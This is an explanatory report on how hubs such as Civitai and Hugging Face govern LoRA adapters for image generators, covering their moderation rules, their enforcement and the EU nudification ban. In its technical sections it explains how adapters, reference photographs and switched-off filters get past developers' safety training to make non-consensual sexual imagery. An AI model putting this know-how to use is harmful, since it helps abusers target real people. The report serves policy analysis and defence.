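# Governing community hubs that distribute adapters and LoRAs for image generators

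## What adapters are and what the hubs do

Community hubs are websites where people publish, find and download model files for AI image generators. Two of the largest are Civitai, an American company that mostly hosts image and video models, and Hugging Face, a general repository that researchers and companies use as much as hobbyists do. A developer such as Stability AI or Black Forest Labs trains a general image generator, called a base model, and releases it to the public. Hobbyists then train small add-on files, called adapters, which make the base model draw a particular face, pose, art style or sexual act, and post them for anyone to use.

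Many adapters are harmless. Others make it easy to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, including images that the base model could not make or that its developer trained it to refuse. Governing the hubs means deciding which files a site may host, who is responsible for them and how to recognise harmful ones. It also depends on how much of a developer's safety work remains effective once anyone can alter the model with a small download.

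Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) used to mean real intimate photographs shared without the subject's consent. The term now also covers synthetic sexual images of real people, which are the main concern here. AI-generated CSAM is child sexual abuse material made wholly or partly with an AI model, regardless of consent and whether or not the child is real. The two categories overlap when the victim is a real child, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts AI-generated CSAM as part of NCII. The tests for them differ in practice. In a safety evaluation described in Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), human labellers judged possible NCII by whether the person was undressed and still identifiable, and possible CSAM by apparent age together with nudity or other sexual features.

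### From prompt to picture

Developers train a diffusion model to remove noise from pictures. They mix random noise into a captioned picture and adjust the model until it can estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They repeat this over a vast collection of pictures, at every noise level from a light speckle to pure static.

To make a new picture, the software starts from static. A network called the text encoder turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers. The main network uses those numbers to estimate which part of the static is noise, the software removes a little of that noise, and the network runs again on what remains. After a few dozen rounds, the result is a picture. The sample code in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the public information page for a small image model, runs fifty rounds. Flux models use a variant in which the network estimates the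 direction from noise towards picture, but the loop is much the same. The software never looks up a stored image. What the model can draw depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and those depend on the pictures in the training set.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed models, which users reach only through the developer's website or programming interface, from open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter on their own computer. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. The hardware barrier has been low for some time. The FLUX.2 klein model needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming card has, and Hugging Face's counter shows about 229,000 downloads of it in one month. A developer who later finds a flaw in an open model can publish a better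 version, but FLUX.2's developer, Black Forest Labs, concedes that nobody can fully withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

### The LoRA correction

Most of a network's weights sit in large tables called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In ordinary retraining, or full fine-tuning, a user may adjust every number in every matrix and ends up with a second model as big as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed something cheaper. They were working on language models, and people who train image generators later took the method over. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. The user leaves the original matrix alone and trains a small correction to it:

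W' = W + sBA

Here W is a matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns, and training does not change it. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and the software can add the two. The rank, r, is a small whole number chosen by the trainer. The scaling factor s sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues use α/r, where α is a constant, so that they can change the rank without having to retune everything else. W' is the matrix the altered model uses. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the altered model at first matches the base model exactly. It moves away from the base model as A and B change.

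A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so training the adapter adjusts 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as the original matrix holds. Rank 16 is a realistic choice, since Civitai sets it as the default for LoRAs on Qwen, one of the image models it supports. If a model of four billion weights consisted entirely of matrices this size, it would take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes a number, while a rank-16 LoRA covering all of it would be small enough to send to a friend, at about 62 megabytes.

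Such a small file can be effective because it adapts the model to only one task. A reduces 4096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4096, so the correction can change each matrix in at most 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a large model to a single task needs few directions, and their results supported this. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two was enough in matrices whose full rank was 12,288, and in one set-up the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Reproducing one person's face or one illustrator's linework is a similarly narrow task.

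A LoRA needs the right base model to work, because it supplies only a correction to be added to that model's weights. Civitai's *SDXL & SD1 LoRA training*, a manual for developers, pairs LoRAs for Stable Diffusion XL with any model in that family, and LoRAs for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 with models in that one. A user can turn the correction up or down, or add corrections from several files to the same W. The user can also subtract BA to get the base model back, or save W' and discard the adapter. The saved W' looks like an ordinary full-size model but contains whatever the LoRA supplied.

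The formula doesn't protect any part of W from change. If the developer's last rounds of training made the model worse at drawing naked bodies, they did so by changing the numbers in W, and sBA is added to those same numbers.

### Other add-ons, and which of them can carry a face

Users mix LoRAs with other kinds of file, and the kinds differ in what they supply.

| Add-on | What it supplies | What happens to the base model | Can the file itself hold a person's likeness? |
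|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | A face, style, object, act or other concept | A small correction is added to its weights | Yes |
| ControlNet | Pose, outline or depth, from a guide image | Its weights stay as they are; a side network steers it | No |
| IP-Adapter | The look of a reference picture | Its weights stay as they are; extra layers feed in the picture | No, the likeness comes from the user's picture |
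| Full fine-tuned checkpoint | Anything that retraining can teach | A new model replaces it | Yes |

A ControlNet makes the generated image follow a guide such as a stick figure or a line drawing. The same ControlNet can be used for images of any number of people, and it doesn't store any of their likenesses. An IP-Adapter turns a reference picture into numbers that the base model can use alongside the prompt. It can reproduce a person's appearance quite well, but only when the user supplies a photograph, and the file on the hub is the same whatever the photograph shows.

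Likeness adapters, which are trained on one real person, are nearly always LoRAs, and making one takes as few as twenty pictures, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Earlier likeness models were full checkpoints. Kamachee and colleagues write that people who misused Stable Diffusion at first mostly made images of celebrities, whom the model could already depict because they were in its training data. They attribute the change to DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from September 2022 that ties a made-up word to one person using three to five photographs. A few pictures from social media or a school yearbook were then enough to target almost anyone.

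The last column of the table matters most for a hub. A moderator can find a likeness LoRA because it has a page, usually a name, and sample images that show whose face it makes. When a user supplies the likeness in their own photograph, the catalogue contains nothing to find. Image generators increasingly allow this. The FLUX.2 klein model accepts several reference pictures without an adapter. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a running copy of the company's changelog, Civitai added the model's successor, Flux.3 Klein, to its generator in October 2026, and it accepts up to ten. Inpainting, in which a model redraws one region of an existing photograph, also needs no likeness file. Removing every likeness adapter from every hub would therefore still leave some ways to make NCII. It would also leave adapters that supply a sexual act or a body rather than a face, which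 users can combine with a reference picture of anyone.

### Where safety can sit

A developer can try to prevent abuse through the training data, the trained weights, an output filter, the licence, or the server that runs the model. Adapters affect each of these differently.

Filtering the training data is the earliest safeguard. Black Forest Labs removes several categories of nude and pornographic material from its training pictures, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that combats online abuse, to remove known CSAM. The company reasons that a model that has seen little of this material is less able to reproduce it or combine it with lawful material into an unlawful picture. Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models on LAION-5B, a weakly curated collection of web images which, as Kamachee and colleagues point out, contained a substantial amount of pornography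 and some CSAM. People who make adapters train them on their own data, which the developer's filtering does not cover.

Developers can also build safeguards into the trained weights. After the main training, they can fine-tune the model so that it no longer depicts a chosen thing, such as nudity or a named person, which is known as concept erasure. Black Forest Labs reports that several rounds of safety fine-tuning cut the rate at which its FLUX.2 models produced forbidden images by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. Cinder, an outside testing firm, ran the evaluation with text prompts and uploaded pictures, but without any LoRAs attached. Black Forest Labs expects its mitigations to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an abuser needs, but this is the developer's own forecast, and the evaluation could not test it.

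Output filters are separate programs that inspect a finished picture and block it if it looks sexual. Stability AI shipped one with Stable Diffusion, but anyone who downloaded the system could switch it off. A user who runs the model at home therefore doesn't need an adapter to get around the filter.

Licences are also hard to enforce on a private computer. Kamachee and colleagues call the terms of use for an open-weight model effectively unenforceable. The terms can also differ within one model family. Black Forest Labs requires anyone who uses its nine-billion-parameter klein models to run filters or review the output by hand. It only encourages filters for the four-billion-parameter models, which it released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The public page for the 4B model lists NCII among forbidden uses, but also states that nothing on the page restricts or modifies the licence.

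The server is the last of the five places, and the only one where an operator can change its rules after release and have the change reach everybody. It is also where the operator decides whether strangers' adapters may run at all. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2, its image generator of April 2022, on its own machines, where it blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked finished pictures, suspended suspicious users and kept changing the rules as problems appeared. Researchers still got some sexual content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no case in which anyone used it successfully and at scale to make NCII of particular people. Part of the reason is surely that Stable Diffusion came out four months later and gave such users an easier option.

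### What a hub offers

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, define these sites by their third-party uploads. That definition excludes Midjourney, a popular image service that runs only its own models, but includes Civitai and Hugging Face, which both offer a good deal more than file storage.

Hubs also provide search and tags, which matter because a likeness adapter that nobody can find does little harm. Civitai's uploaders can label a file with tags such as "Celebrity", which helps a user looking for an actress. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model under that tag for their study. Preview images show what a file does before anyone downloads it. On Civitai, they come from the uploader and from other users, whose pictures appear in a gallery on the model's page.

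Both sites will also train a model for the user. On Hugging Face, users can do this without writing code by uploading a dataset to AutoTrain. Civitai charges 500 Buzz, its site currency, for a default LoRA on the older Stable Diffusion models. Training typically takes three to fifteen minutes, and the site returns the files with sample images and a moderation status for the training pictures. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's figure of 446,000 LoRAs trained through the site in 2024. Both sites also let users generate images. Civitai runs base models with users' adapters attached. Hugging Face hosts Spaces, small applications that run a model in the browser, and charges by the hour for the hardware they use.

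Users can also pay each other for work. They buy Buzz, which 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* describes as the currency they spend to generate images. They can post a public request, called a bounty, that offers Buzz for an adapter, a model or an image. In November 2026 Civitai added direct commissions, in which a customer hires a creator to make, say, a LoRA or a music video, and the site holds the Buzz until the customer accepts the work. A hub with all of these functions does much more than store files, since it can supply the tools, the training, the finished image and a way to pay someone else to do the whole job.

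Most of these tools serve ordinary purposes. Hawkins and colleagues list animation, urban design, education and advertising among the uses of image generators, and the example in Civitai's training manual is a LoRA of cats. In autumn 2026 the site was running art contests and illustrated serial stories to which any user could add a chapter. But Wagner and Cetinić (2026), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from the site and found that the share of "not safe for work" material rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That category includes drawings and invented adults, so it does not measure NCII, but a moderator looking for NCII on Civitai has to pick it out from a large amount of sexual material that the site allows.

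How well a hub can do that depends on whether it hosts a file or runs it. A hub that only hosts the file sees the file, title, tags and previews, and nothing after the download. If it runs the model, it also sees the prompt, the choice of adapters, any reference photograph and the finished picture, and it can stop the job at any of those points. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML, whose servers ran Civitai's generator at the time, put a filter on every picture the generator produced. A Civitai community manager told users a few hours later and warned that the filter would probably block perfectly safe images too. The filter applied to all of the site's generations on OctoML's servers at once, but it had no effect on anyone who had already downloaded the same adapters.

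A hub can also set different rules for hosting a model and for running it. In June 2022 a YouTuber uploaded to Hugging Face a language model he had trained on posts from an extremist message board. The chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed leaving the file up with stronger warnings but disabling the buttons that let visitors try it or deploy it in one click. The staff later blocked access altogether. Civitai makes a similar distinction for licences. On civitai.red, its sister site for mature content, the generator now puts an "SFW only" badge on base models whose licences prohibit such content. A hub therefore has some chance of enforcing, on its own machines, a licence term that a home user could ignore.

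## The rules the hubs have written and how they enforce them

Hugging Face and Civitai both grew popular before they had written much about what people could upload. Hugging Face's first terms of service, dated 31 May 2021, let the company remove anything it had "a concern about" and contained little else on moderation. Civitai went online in late 2022 with almost no moderation. When users on Reddit asked about its legal responsibilities, the staff replied that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting agreement and that none of them were lawyers. Gorwa and Veale reconstructed this history from policies, archived pages and forum threads. Their work, finished in November 2023, covers the first real rules on each site but not the bans of 2025.

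### A model as content and as a tool

Gorwa and Veale argue that a hub has to treat a model both as content and as a generator of new content. A model is content because people can extract material it was trained on. GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data. If anyone can retrieve an illegal picture from a model with a simple prompt, Gorwa and Veale see little difference between hosting that model and hosting a compressed file containing the picture. A model can also recombine what it has learned into something that was in no training file, such as a new painting in a living artist's style. A likeness adapter does this with a face. The pictures used to train it may all be innocent portraits, so a moderator who got hold of them would find nothing to object to.

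A model is also a tool, and a fan artist and a stalker can use the same one. Gorwa and Veale describe three ways a hub can judge a model. It can consider the intended use, which moderators can usually infer from the title and description. It can consider misuse that has already happened, which requires finding out what people do with the file elsewhere. Or it can consider what the file is likely to make possible, which requires testing and some foresight. Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility regardless of intent or knowledge).

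A hub that judges adapters by their intended use would allow a LoRA of a film actress posted as fan art with clothed sample pictures. A hub that judges them by known misuse would probably allow it too, since any misuse happens on users' home computers, where the hub can't see it. Only a hub that considers what the LoRA can do when a user adds a second adapter that supplies nudity would reject it.

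### Civitai's rule on real people

In mid-2023, after users complained about sexual content and young-looking figures, Civitai published a longer content policy. It banned images of child abuse, including cartoons, and images of sexual violence. It also strictly prohibited "[p]ortraying real people in any mature or suggestive context" and required pictures of them to follow a "conservative high school dress code".

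The rule governed pictures on the site but had much less effect on the files that made them. An uploader could post a LoRA of an actress as long as the sample images were decent, and anyone could then download it and combine it with a pornographic adapter on their own computer. In November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to every image that users generated on the site, apparently whether or not they posted it. Gorwa and Veale point out that the change still left unclear when Civitai would act against the tools themselves. One user responded to the stricter enforcement by spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favourites.

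Civitai also relied on uploaders to mark models that represented a real person or a minor, and human moderators reviewed new images made with those models. Gorwa and Veale thought it unlikely that anyone intending to make abusive material would mark their model. They also cited an August 2023 investigation by 404 Media, which found that uploaders were training models to reproduce a particular person's features without saying so.

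Bounties, which Civitai launched in autumn 2023, made the gap more obvious. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports that many of the early requests were for celebrities and influencers, nearly all of them women, and that at least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online. Civitai added a rule on bounties in August 2024 but kept hosting likeness adapters until spring 2025.

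The first big change came in April 2025, under pressure from payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, stopped paying creators for content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, then banned "any depiction of a real person, regardless of context or rating". The ban covers models as well as images, and private individuals as well as public figures. It also covers fan art of a character as played by a particular actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. The company said it had to complete the change that week to continue talks with payment partners, and also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Uploaders could still reach their own files for a short time before Civitai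 deleted them.

This closed the gap in the older rule, at least on paper. A moderator no longer has to guess what strangers will do with the actress's LoRA, because training it on a real woman is enough to break the rule. The ban also covers satire, harmless portraits and people's adapters of their own faces. Civitai acknowledged that likeness content had value, and said it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent that might let some of it return. The ban doesn't cover adapters for sexual acts or bodies.

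### Hugging Face's rule on consent

Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the extremist message-board model when it arrived in June 2022. The company's first attempt at one, that August, separated "human" content such as comments from "technical" content such as models and datasets. It set guidelines for comments, while models got a public discussion page where the company invited feedback. In June 2023 Hugging Face dropped the distinction and published a single list of restricted content for everything on the site.

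The August 2023 version of that list restricts sexual content made "without explicit consent of the people represented", along with all sexual content involving minors. A separate item restricts any content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Read literally, that item would forbid nearly every celebrity LoRA on the site, including those that don't produce nudity. Hugging Face explains in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it intends consent to apply both to what users see and to how others represent a person's identity. The company says that when its staff assess a model, they consider where it came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

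The emphasis of Hugging Face's policy had not changed much by May 2026. A copy from that month, quoted in *Hugging Face Content Policy* by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, still restricts underage nudity and sexual content "created without explicit consent". Another clause in the same copy lets the company moderate types of content not on the list, with consent as "a core value". If others could use a file to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material, the policy requires the uploader to take steps to reduce that risk before posting it.

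Hugging Face therefore has the authority it needs to remove likeness adapters, but it has not always used it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a large collection that users had copied from Civitai after the May 2025 ban. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still online more than a week after 404 Media's report, including at least one aimed explicitly at sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness. That last case is clear under any view of consent, which suggests that the weakness was in enforcement rather than in the wording of the rules.

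### Licences as rules

Gorwa and Veale identify four practices hubs have developed for moderating models: limiting access, enforcing licences, automated moderation, and making policy in the open. Hugging Face has relied on licences more than most hubs. Its 2023 list of restricted content includes content that violates "an applicable License", and the company has promoted a family of licences called OpenRAIL, which withdraw permission from anyone who uses a model for certain purposes, such as making realistic depictions of people or events without disclosing that they are synthetic. The share of the site's model repositories with an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later.

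In 2023 Hugging Face took down a user's model that apparently let people make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing whatever they liked. It acted after receiving a request, which it published with parts redacted. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, whose developers had banned its use for "religious and political activities". Hugging Face therefore enforced a developer's licence clause against what looks like ordinary political satire. GitHub, the software repository owned by Microsoft, had received a demand about similar Xi voice models in 2021, and many of them stayed available to visitors in Europe.

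OpenRAIL is also poorly suited to sexual deepfakes. A moderator who applies it to a pornographic adapter has to decide whether the output is "realistic", even though the dispute is about consent. The licence also does nothing about the upload of the base model, and the developer who issued it has no obligation to enforce it. Gorwa and Veale conclude that if the hub has to enforce licences, they become a more expensive, less consistent and narrower form of content moderation.

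Licences have more effect when the hub runs the model. Stability AI's acceptable use policy prohibited sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. The day before, Civitai withdrew the company's core models from its image generator, so users could no longer run them on the site. Civitai explained in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it had to do this to stay compliant.

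### GitHub, Tensor.Art and the comparison

GitHub mostly hosts software, so it has dealt with programs that make deepfakes more than with catalogues of faces. In 2018 it seems to have started requiring a login to view a popular face-swapping program, and to have dropped the requirement the following year. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, although Gorwa and Veale still found imitations on the site in autumn 2023. GitHub's policy *Synthetic media and AI tools* now bans projects that "are designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" using such tools to make NCII or CSAM. Reviewers consider a project's context, including how its makers configured and marketed it.

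Tensor.Art is a Hong Kong site founded in 2023 that resembles Civitai. Around the time of Civitai's changes, it restricted models, tools and posts that involved pornography or real celebrities, again because of payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art called the restriction temporary.

| Hub | What the rule forbids or restricts | What a moderator has to establish |
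|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Any likeness of a real person; mature content on civitai.com | Whether the file reproduces a real person |
| Hugging Face | Sexual content made without explicit consent | Whether the person agreed |
| GitHub | Projects designed for or promoting NCII | What the project is for |
| Tensor.Art | Pornography and celebrity models, "temporarily" | Whether the file is pornographic or shows a celebrity |

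Civitai's rule on real people is the bluntest and the easiest to apply. GitHub's rule works well against an app that advertises undressing, but a likeness LoRA with a neutral description and clothed samples might well pass, since nothing about its presentation suggests abuse. Tensor.Art's restriction covers celebrities, whom moderators are most likely to recognise, but not ex-partners or classmates, who are far less able to find the file and complain.

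The hubs' rules on minors differ less. Civitai, Hugging Face and GitHub all ban sexual material involving children, regardless of consent. Civitai's 2023 policy also had a separate page on photorealistic minors, because an adapter that draws an ordinary child becomes dangerous when a user combines it with an adapter for sexual content.

Proof of consent is the least developed part of the hubs' rules. Hugging Face's 2023 list requires consent but doesn't say how an uploader would prove it. A moderator looking at a LoRA of an unknown woman can't tell whether she trained it herself, sold her likeness or has never heard of it. In 2025 Civitai decided to refuse all three until it had a way to check. That check would have to establish who the person is, that the training pictures show that person, and what uses the person agreed to. The agreed uses are the hardest to deal with because people can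 download the file and combine it with anything.

### From upload to removal

Enforcement starts when someone posts a file. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai's account of its own moderation, lists software that scans model descriptions, articles, comments and usernames. In October 2026, according to Releasebot, the site also began refusing uploads of model files that another creator already had live, to protect creators. The same kind of check could stop someone from re-uploading an adapter that moderators had removed, if the file was unchanged.

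A human used to review a likeness adapter's images only if the uploader had tagged it, so uploaders could avoid review by leaving the tag box blank. Civitai now also runs detection for celebrities and other persons of interest, so it no longer depends entirely on honest tags. This detection presumably needs some record of a face to recognize it, so it helps a famous actress much more than a student whose face is in no database.

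The site also inspects the preview pictures. In 2023 it sent every uploaded image to Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image classifier, which flagged possible mature content. Many users complained on the forums about false alarms, while some seriously objectionable models stayed up. In March 2025 Civitai added a vision-language model, which can check a picture against a written rule, to scan the images that its generator produced. It also began working with the company Moonbounce, whose software lets policy staff draft a rule, test it on hundreds of stored images and correct it without waiting for an engineer. When payment companies required new categories in April 2025, Civitai added them in hours instead of the weeks the old system would have taken.

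Civitai also gets its users to rate images, through a game called Knights of New Order, which launched in May 2025 and was collecting millions of ratings a month by November. Under the rules of November 2026, players who have reached the rank of Knight earn between a quarter and three eighths of one Buzz for each correct vote. A player at the highest rank would need about 2,700 correct votes in a day to reach the maximum payout of 1,000 Buzz, so the scheme rewards quick judgements. Players rate how mature an image is. Their ratings can correct a classifier that mistook a beach photograph for pornography, but even an accurate rating of a clothed preview doesn't show what else the adapter can draw.

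A hub that generates images on its own servers can also screen prompts and control which adapters the model uses. 404 Media reported that an early measure on Civitai's generator automatically altered every request for mature images so that the result would not contain children. By the start of 2025, the prompt filter used pattern-matching rules that covered 18,000 concepts and their variations, with OpenAI's moderation service as a second check. Civitai had also trained its own LoRAs that kept certain kinds of content from appearing together in one picture. Users employ LoRAs to add forbidden concepts, but LoRAs can apparently also help suppress them, as long as the hub controls which adapters the model runs with. The company admits that the system was brittle. A developer had to write and deploy a patch for each new evasion, and the problem continued for days in the meantime.

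Hubs can also gate models, though they use the word for different things. Hugging Face lets an uploader require visitors to accept a licence and give contact details before downloading. It did not normally verify those details, which Gorwa and Veale suggest made the step closer to "friction theatre" than to real prevention. For Meta's LLaMA 2 language models, it admitted only people on a list of approved email addresses. Gorwa and Veale also note that users put Meta's earlier LLaMA model on BitTorrent soon after Meta had restricted it to researchers. On Civitai, creators gate versions of a model mostly to charge for it. Since November 2026 they have been able to make gift links, each of which lets up to 100 people into a gated version for free. On both hubs the uploader decides who gets access, and someone who uploads a likeness adapter without permission has little reason to be strict.

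If no earlier check has stopped a file, someone has to report it. Hugging Face provides a flag button for models, datasets, Spaces and discussions, and says it wants people affected by a file to have a say, as well as those who contribute to the site. Civitai has also promised tools for user reports. But people can only report an adapter they know exists, and a private individual may never visit either site. Complaining has not always helped, either. When an artist known as SamDoesArts objected to a model that imitated his style, Civitai's staff replied that they would leave such models up and hold a contest for the best imitation. That dispute dates from the site's early days and concerned style rather than nudity, but the reply still gives people little encouragement to report a file.

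Hugging Face has removed models in different ways. It blocked downloads of the message-board model but left its page and the argument about it public, and it deleted the Xi models' pages along with their discussions. Hugging Face and Civitai can also act against accounts. In 2023 Gorwa and Veale thought Civitai seemed reluctant to do this and preferred to remove the model or image. By October 2026 Civitai had an appeals form, which it linked to for owners of removed models, and an appeal box on the screen banned users see. Bans and login walls do little if people can open new accounts. The obvious remedy is to tie accounts to real identities, but that creates privacy problems.

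### Deciding in public

Hugging Face debated its first hard case on the model's discussion page, where the model's creator could reply. Its staff explained there that they had looked for a licence or gate that would limit the model to research and had not found one. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that openness leaves a company with less control over risk, and that models get harder to moderate as they become able to produce more kinds of content. GitHub also discussed its rules publicly in 2021. After it removed a security researcher's demonstration of a flaw in Microsoft's email software and security experts protested, it published a draft policy, then narrowed it after they commented.

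This works for a few notable disputes, but Gorwa and Veale doubt that a large site could do it for every contested file. There was no such discussion of the Xi removals. Expertise also costs money. In 2020 GitHub took down a tool for downloading YouTube videos at the request of the American recording industry, then restored it after getting legal advice and set up a $1 million defence fund for developers. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023 and pieced together its policies partly from suggestions on Reddit.

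### What the hubs count

Civitai has joined the Safety by Design programme run by Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. In its pledge, Civitai promises to publish a progress report every three months, remove models built to produce AI-generated CSAM, and host other people's models in a way that "minimizes" the number capable of producing it. The promise to minimize is weaker than a ban but probably more honest, since a general model can often combine lawful concepts into unlawful pictures. According to the pledge, Civitai does not develop models. However, it does train adapters for its users, so the commitments on checking training data should matter to it more than that statement suggests.

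In its November 2025 description of its moderation, Civitai mentions the 18,000 filtered concepts and the millions of monthly ratings, and confirms that Thorn helps detect CSAM in both uploaded and generated pictures. The description includes no count of removed adapters or banned accounts, and no error rate for any filter. Hugging Face keeps a public record of takedown requests from governments and industry. In November 2023, the record had ten entries, and the site had more than 300,000 model repositories. According to its notices, GitHub offered developers legal help in disputes over copy protection more than forty times between June 2021 and September 2023.

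These figures describe how busy the moderators and their software are. Judging how well a rule on likeness adapters works would require knowing how many such files users uploaded, how many the site caught, how long it took to catch them, and how often people had downloaded them by then. A hub can work out at least the last two from its records.

### Two Civitais and a sale

Civitai began separating its content in October 2025, when it launched Civitai Green, a site without mature content that accepted card payments through Stripe. It also divided its currency, Buzz, by colour to keep the two sites' money separate. Green Buzz worked only on the new site, yellow Buzz worked only on the original one, and blue Buzz worked on both but only for safe content. In April 2026, the main address, civitai.com, became the safe-for-work site and mature content moved to civitai.red, according to TechTactician's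 *6 Sites Like Civitai*.

The two sites still largely share a catalogue. Since November 2026, an uploader can give a model one title, description and cover on civitai.com and another set on civitai.red, but both listings have the same files, downloads and reviews. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content as the uploader types and again on saving. This check may satisfy a payment company that objects to what its customers see. As a safeguard against misuse, it has the same weakness as the 2023 rule, because it covers how the model is displayed rather than the file. The ban on real people, by contrast, applies to the file itself.

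On 3 September 2026, the AI chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 3 million models, 1 million applications and 18 million users. He promised that it would remain open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. He listed safety among the things Nvidia could help improve, but announced no change to the content rules.

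Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not complete. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the sale would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Reuters' sources (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Those questions concern competition, and a regulator could approve the sale without considering likeness adapters. On 4 December the companies were still aiming to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory clearance (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). Hugging Face would stay independent under the proposal, so its present staff would presumably still decide what "explicit consent" requires.

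## What the law requires of sites that host tools

The hubs wrote the rules described so far and can change them. The law is harder to change, but most of it covers pictures and the people who make or share them. Since 2025, some legislators have also begun to regulate the tools. Neither kind of law clearly covers a site that stores other people's tools.

One example makes the regimes easier to compare. A man trains a LoRA on thirty ordinary photographs of his former girlfriend, who is not a public figure, and posts it on a hub with clothed preview images. The hub hosts no nude pictures of her, but a stranger could download the LoRA, combine it with an adapter for generating nudity, and make non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of her on their own computer.

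### The EU ban on nudification systems

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, did not mention nudification. The Council of member-state governments added a ban on nudification in its negotiating position of March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban became law that July in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and began to apply on 2 December.

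Under the EU AI Act, nobody may place on the EU market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Further paragraphs narrow both bans, with different conditions for providers and deployers.

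Under the AI Act, a provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this includes providers based outside the EU, such as those in the United States or Hong Kong. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make the banned material. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against such material, and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification to achieve.

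Under the AI Act, a deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional capacity. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The exception probably covers most people who would misuse the girlfriend's LoRA at home. *Unmoderated by Design*, a report on Hugging Face for the research group AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), therefore seems too broad in describing the ban as also targeting users who create such images. A separate 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, creating sexual deepfakes and then making them available to the public. Someone who makes such a picture and keeps it to himself may escape both EU measures, although national law may still apply.

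#### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The recitals of the EU regulation, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give examples of measures: cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and finished pictures, detecting abuse, and accepting complaints. Providers don't have to adopt them all, but their measures must be reasonable for the particular system. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them.

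A provider that learns of a successful evasion has to respond, but its duties depend partly on how it released the system, and the recitals specifically mention open-source releases. A developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded, so a developer of open weights would have to do more before release.

A stricter rule applies to systems built to make intimate images of real people. Their safeguards should include a "reliable" way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. If "reliable" has its ordinary meaning, a box where the user simply promises that the person agreed would not be enough.

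#### Whether an adapter is an AI system

The girlfriend's LoRA probably falls outside the ban as long as the hub only stores it. The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, and under its recitals a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A LoRA is not even a complete model. This LoRA's clothed previews also don't indicate that its purpose is to make nude pictures.

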